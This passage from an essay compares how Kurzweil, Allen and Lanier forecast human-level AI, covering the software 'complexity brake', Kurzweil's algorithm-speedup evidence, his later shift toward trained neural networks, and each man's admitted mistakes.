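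They also wrote, in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, that people couldn't create the necessary software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They expected progress towards this understanding to slow because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They didn't think a wiring map of the brain would be enough either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from a diagram of its anatomy alone.

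AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI requires software, and that to create it, developers must understand the brain, duplicate it or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts commented that he hadn't supported this well because, without measurements of both, slow progress and a long way to go don't show that people will miss a particular date.

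Kurzweil's reply contained his best evidence yet about software. He quoted a report by President Obama's science advisers on a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. This is a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000:

1,000 × 43,000 = 43 million.

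Over fifteen years, processor speed therefore doubled about every eighteen months and the efficiency of the algorithms about once a year. This was a much stronger answer to Lanier than the six-year figure, because it measured software and hardware on the same scale, and software had improved faster. But the evidence came from a single mathematical problem that specialists had worked hard on, and Kurzweil couldn't assume that software for intelligence would improve as quickly.

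Allen was right that understanding the brain would take a long time, but wrong to think that AI depended on it. Developers built AI "from scratch" by training networks on data, and any recent language model can answer the question about the tightrope walker. Kurzweil didn't clearly foresee this either. In early 2011, The Scientist's *Speaking of Science* quoted his prediction that scientists would have modelled all the brain's regions by 2029, and that this would supply the methods for making machines with human intelligence. Both men expected AI to come from understanding the brain, but they disagreed about how long that would take.

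### What Kurzweil kept and dropped

Kurzweil developed his own theory of the brain in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). He described the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers, each of which combines simpler patterns into more complicated ones. In December 2012 he joined Google to work on programs that understand language, and his team contributed to the system that suggests short email replies. The language models that later became so capable came mostly from other people's work on transformers.

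In his next major book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his most famous predictions, that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that people would merge with AI by 2045. He told *The Observer* in June 2024 that he had been consistent, and that 2029 now looked conservative compared with some other people's forecasts. He was still predicting the merger when he spoke at MIT in October 2025.

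The book's explanation of how AI came about is different, though. Kurzweil credits neural networks with many layers, which he says became practical once computation was cheap enough. He still compares them with the neocortex, but only in general structure, whereas in 2001 he promised models of each brain region. His date for human-level AI now hardly depends on further neuroscience, and detailed brain scanning matters mainly to his forecasts about people, such as copying someone's memories and personality in the 2040s.

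Kurzweil also reduced his estimate of the brain's speed to about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, because most neurons fire far less often than he had assumed. His hardware forecast for 2020 holds under the new estimate, but that estimate is one two-hundredth of the one he used when he made the forecast.

### Which mistakes have they admitted?

Lanier's clearest admission of error concerns a figure he gave in a January 2003 interview, when he said that without a new approach, nobody would write programs longer than about ten million lines, however fast processors became. Sky Lemon (2003) posted the claim on Slashdot in *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, where one reader pointed out that anyone could link two such programs and get twenty million. "I goofed", Lanier wrote on his website. He explained that he had missed the error when he checked the interview and that the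 figure should have been higher, but he didn't give a new one and said the number wasn't important to the idea. Without a number, the claim is very hard to test. The Linux kernel alone now has more than thirty million lines, and its developers still connect its parts by exact protocols.

Kurzweil has admitted that individual forecasts were wrong, including three he made for 2009. He presented the lower estimate of the brain's speed as a refinement, saying the old figure had been deliberately cautious.

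Neither man seems to have publicly withdrawn the part of his argument that failed. Lanier has praised AI for making computers less rigid, but he hasn't said that this undermines his case against Kurzweil. Kurzweil has moved from models of brain regions to networks trained on data, though he describes the change as a continuation of his plan.
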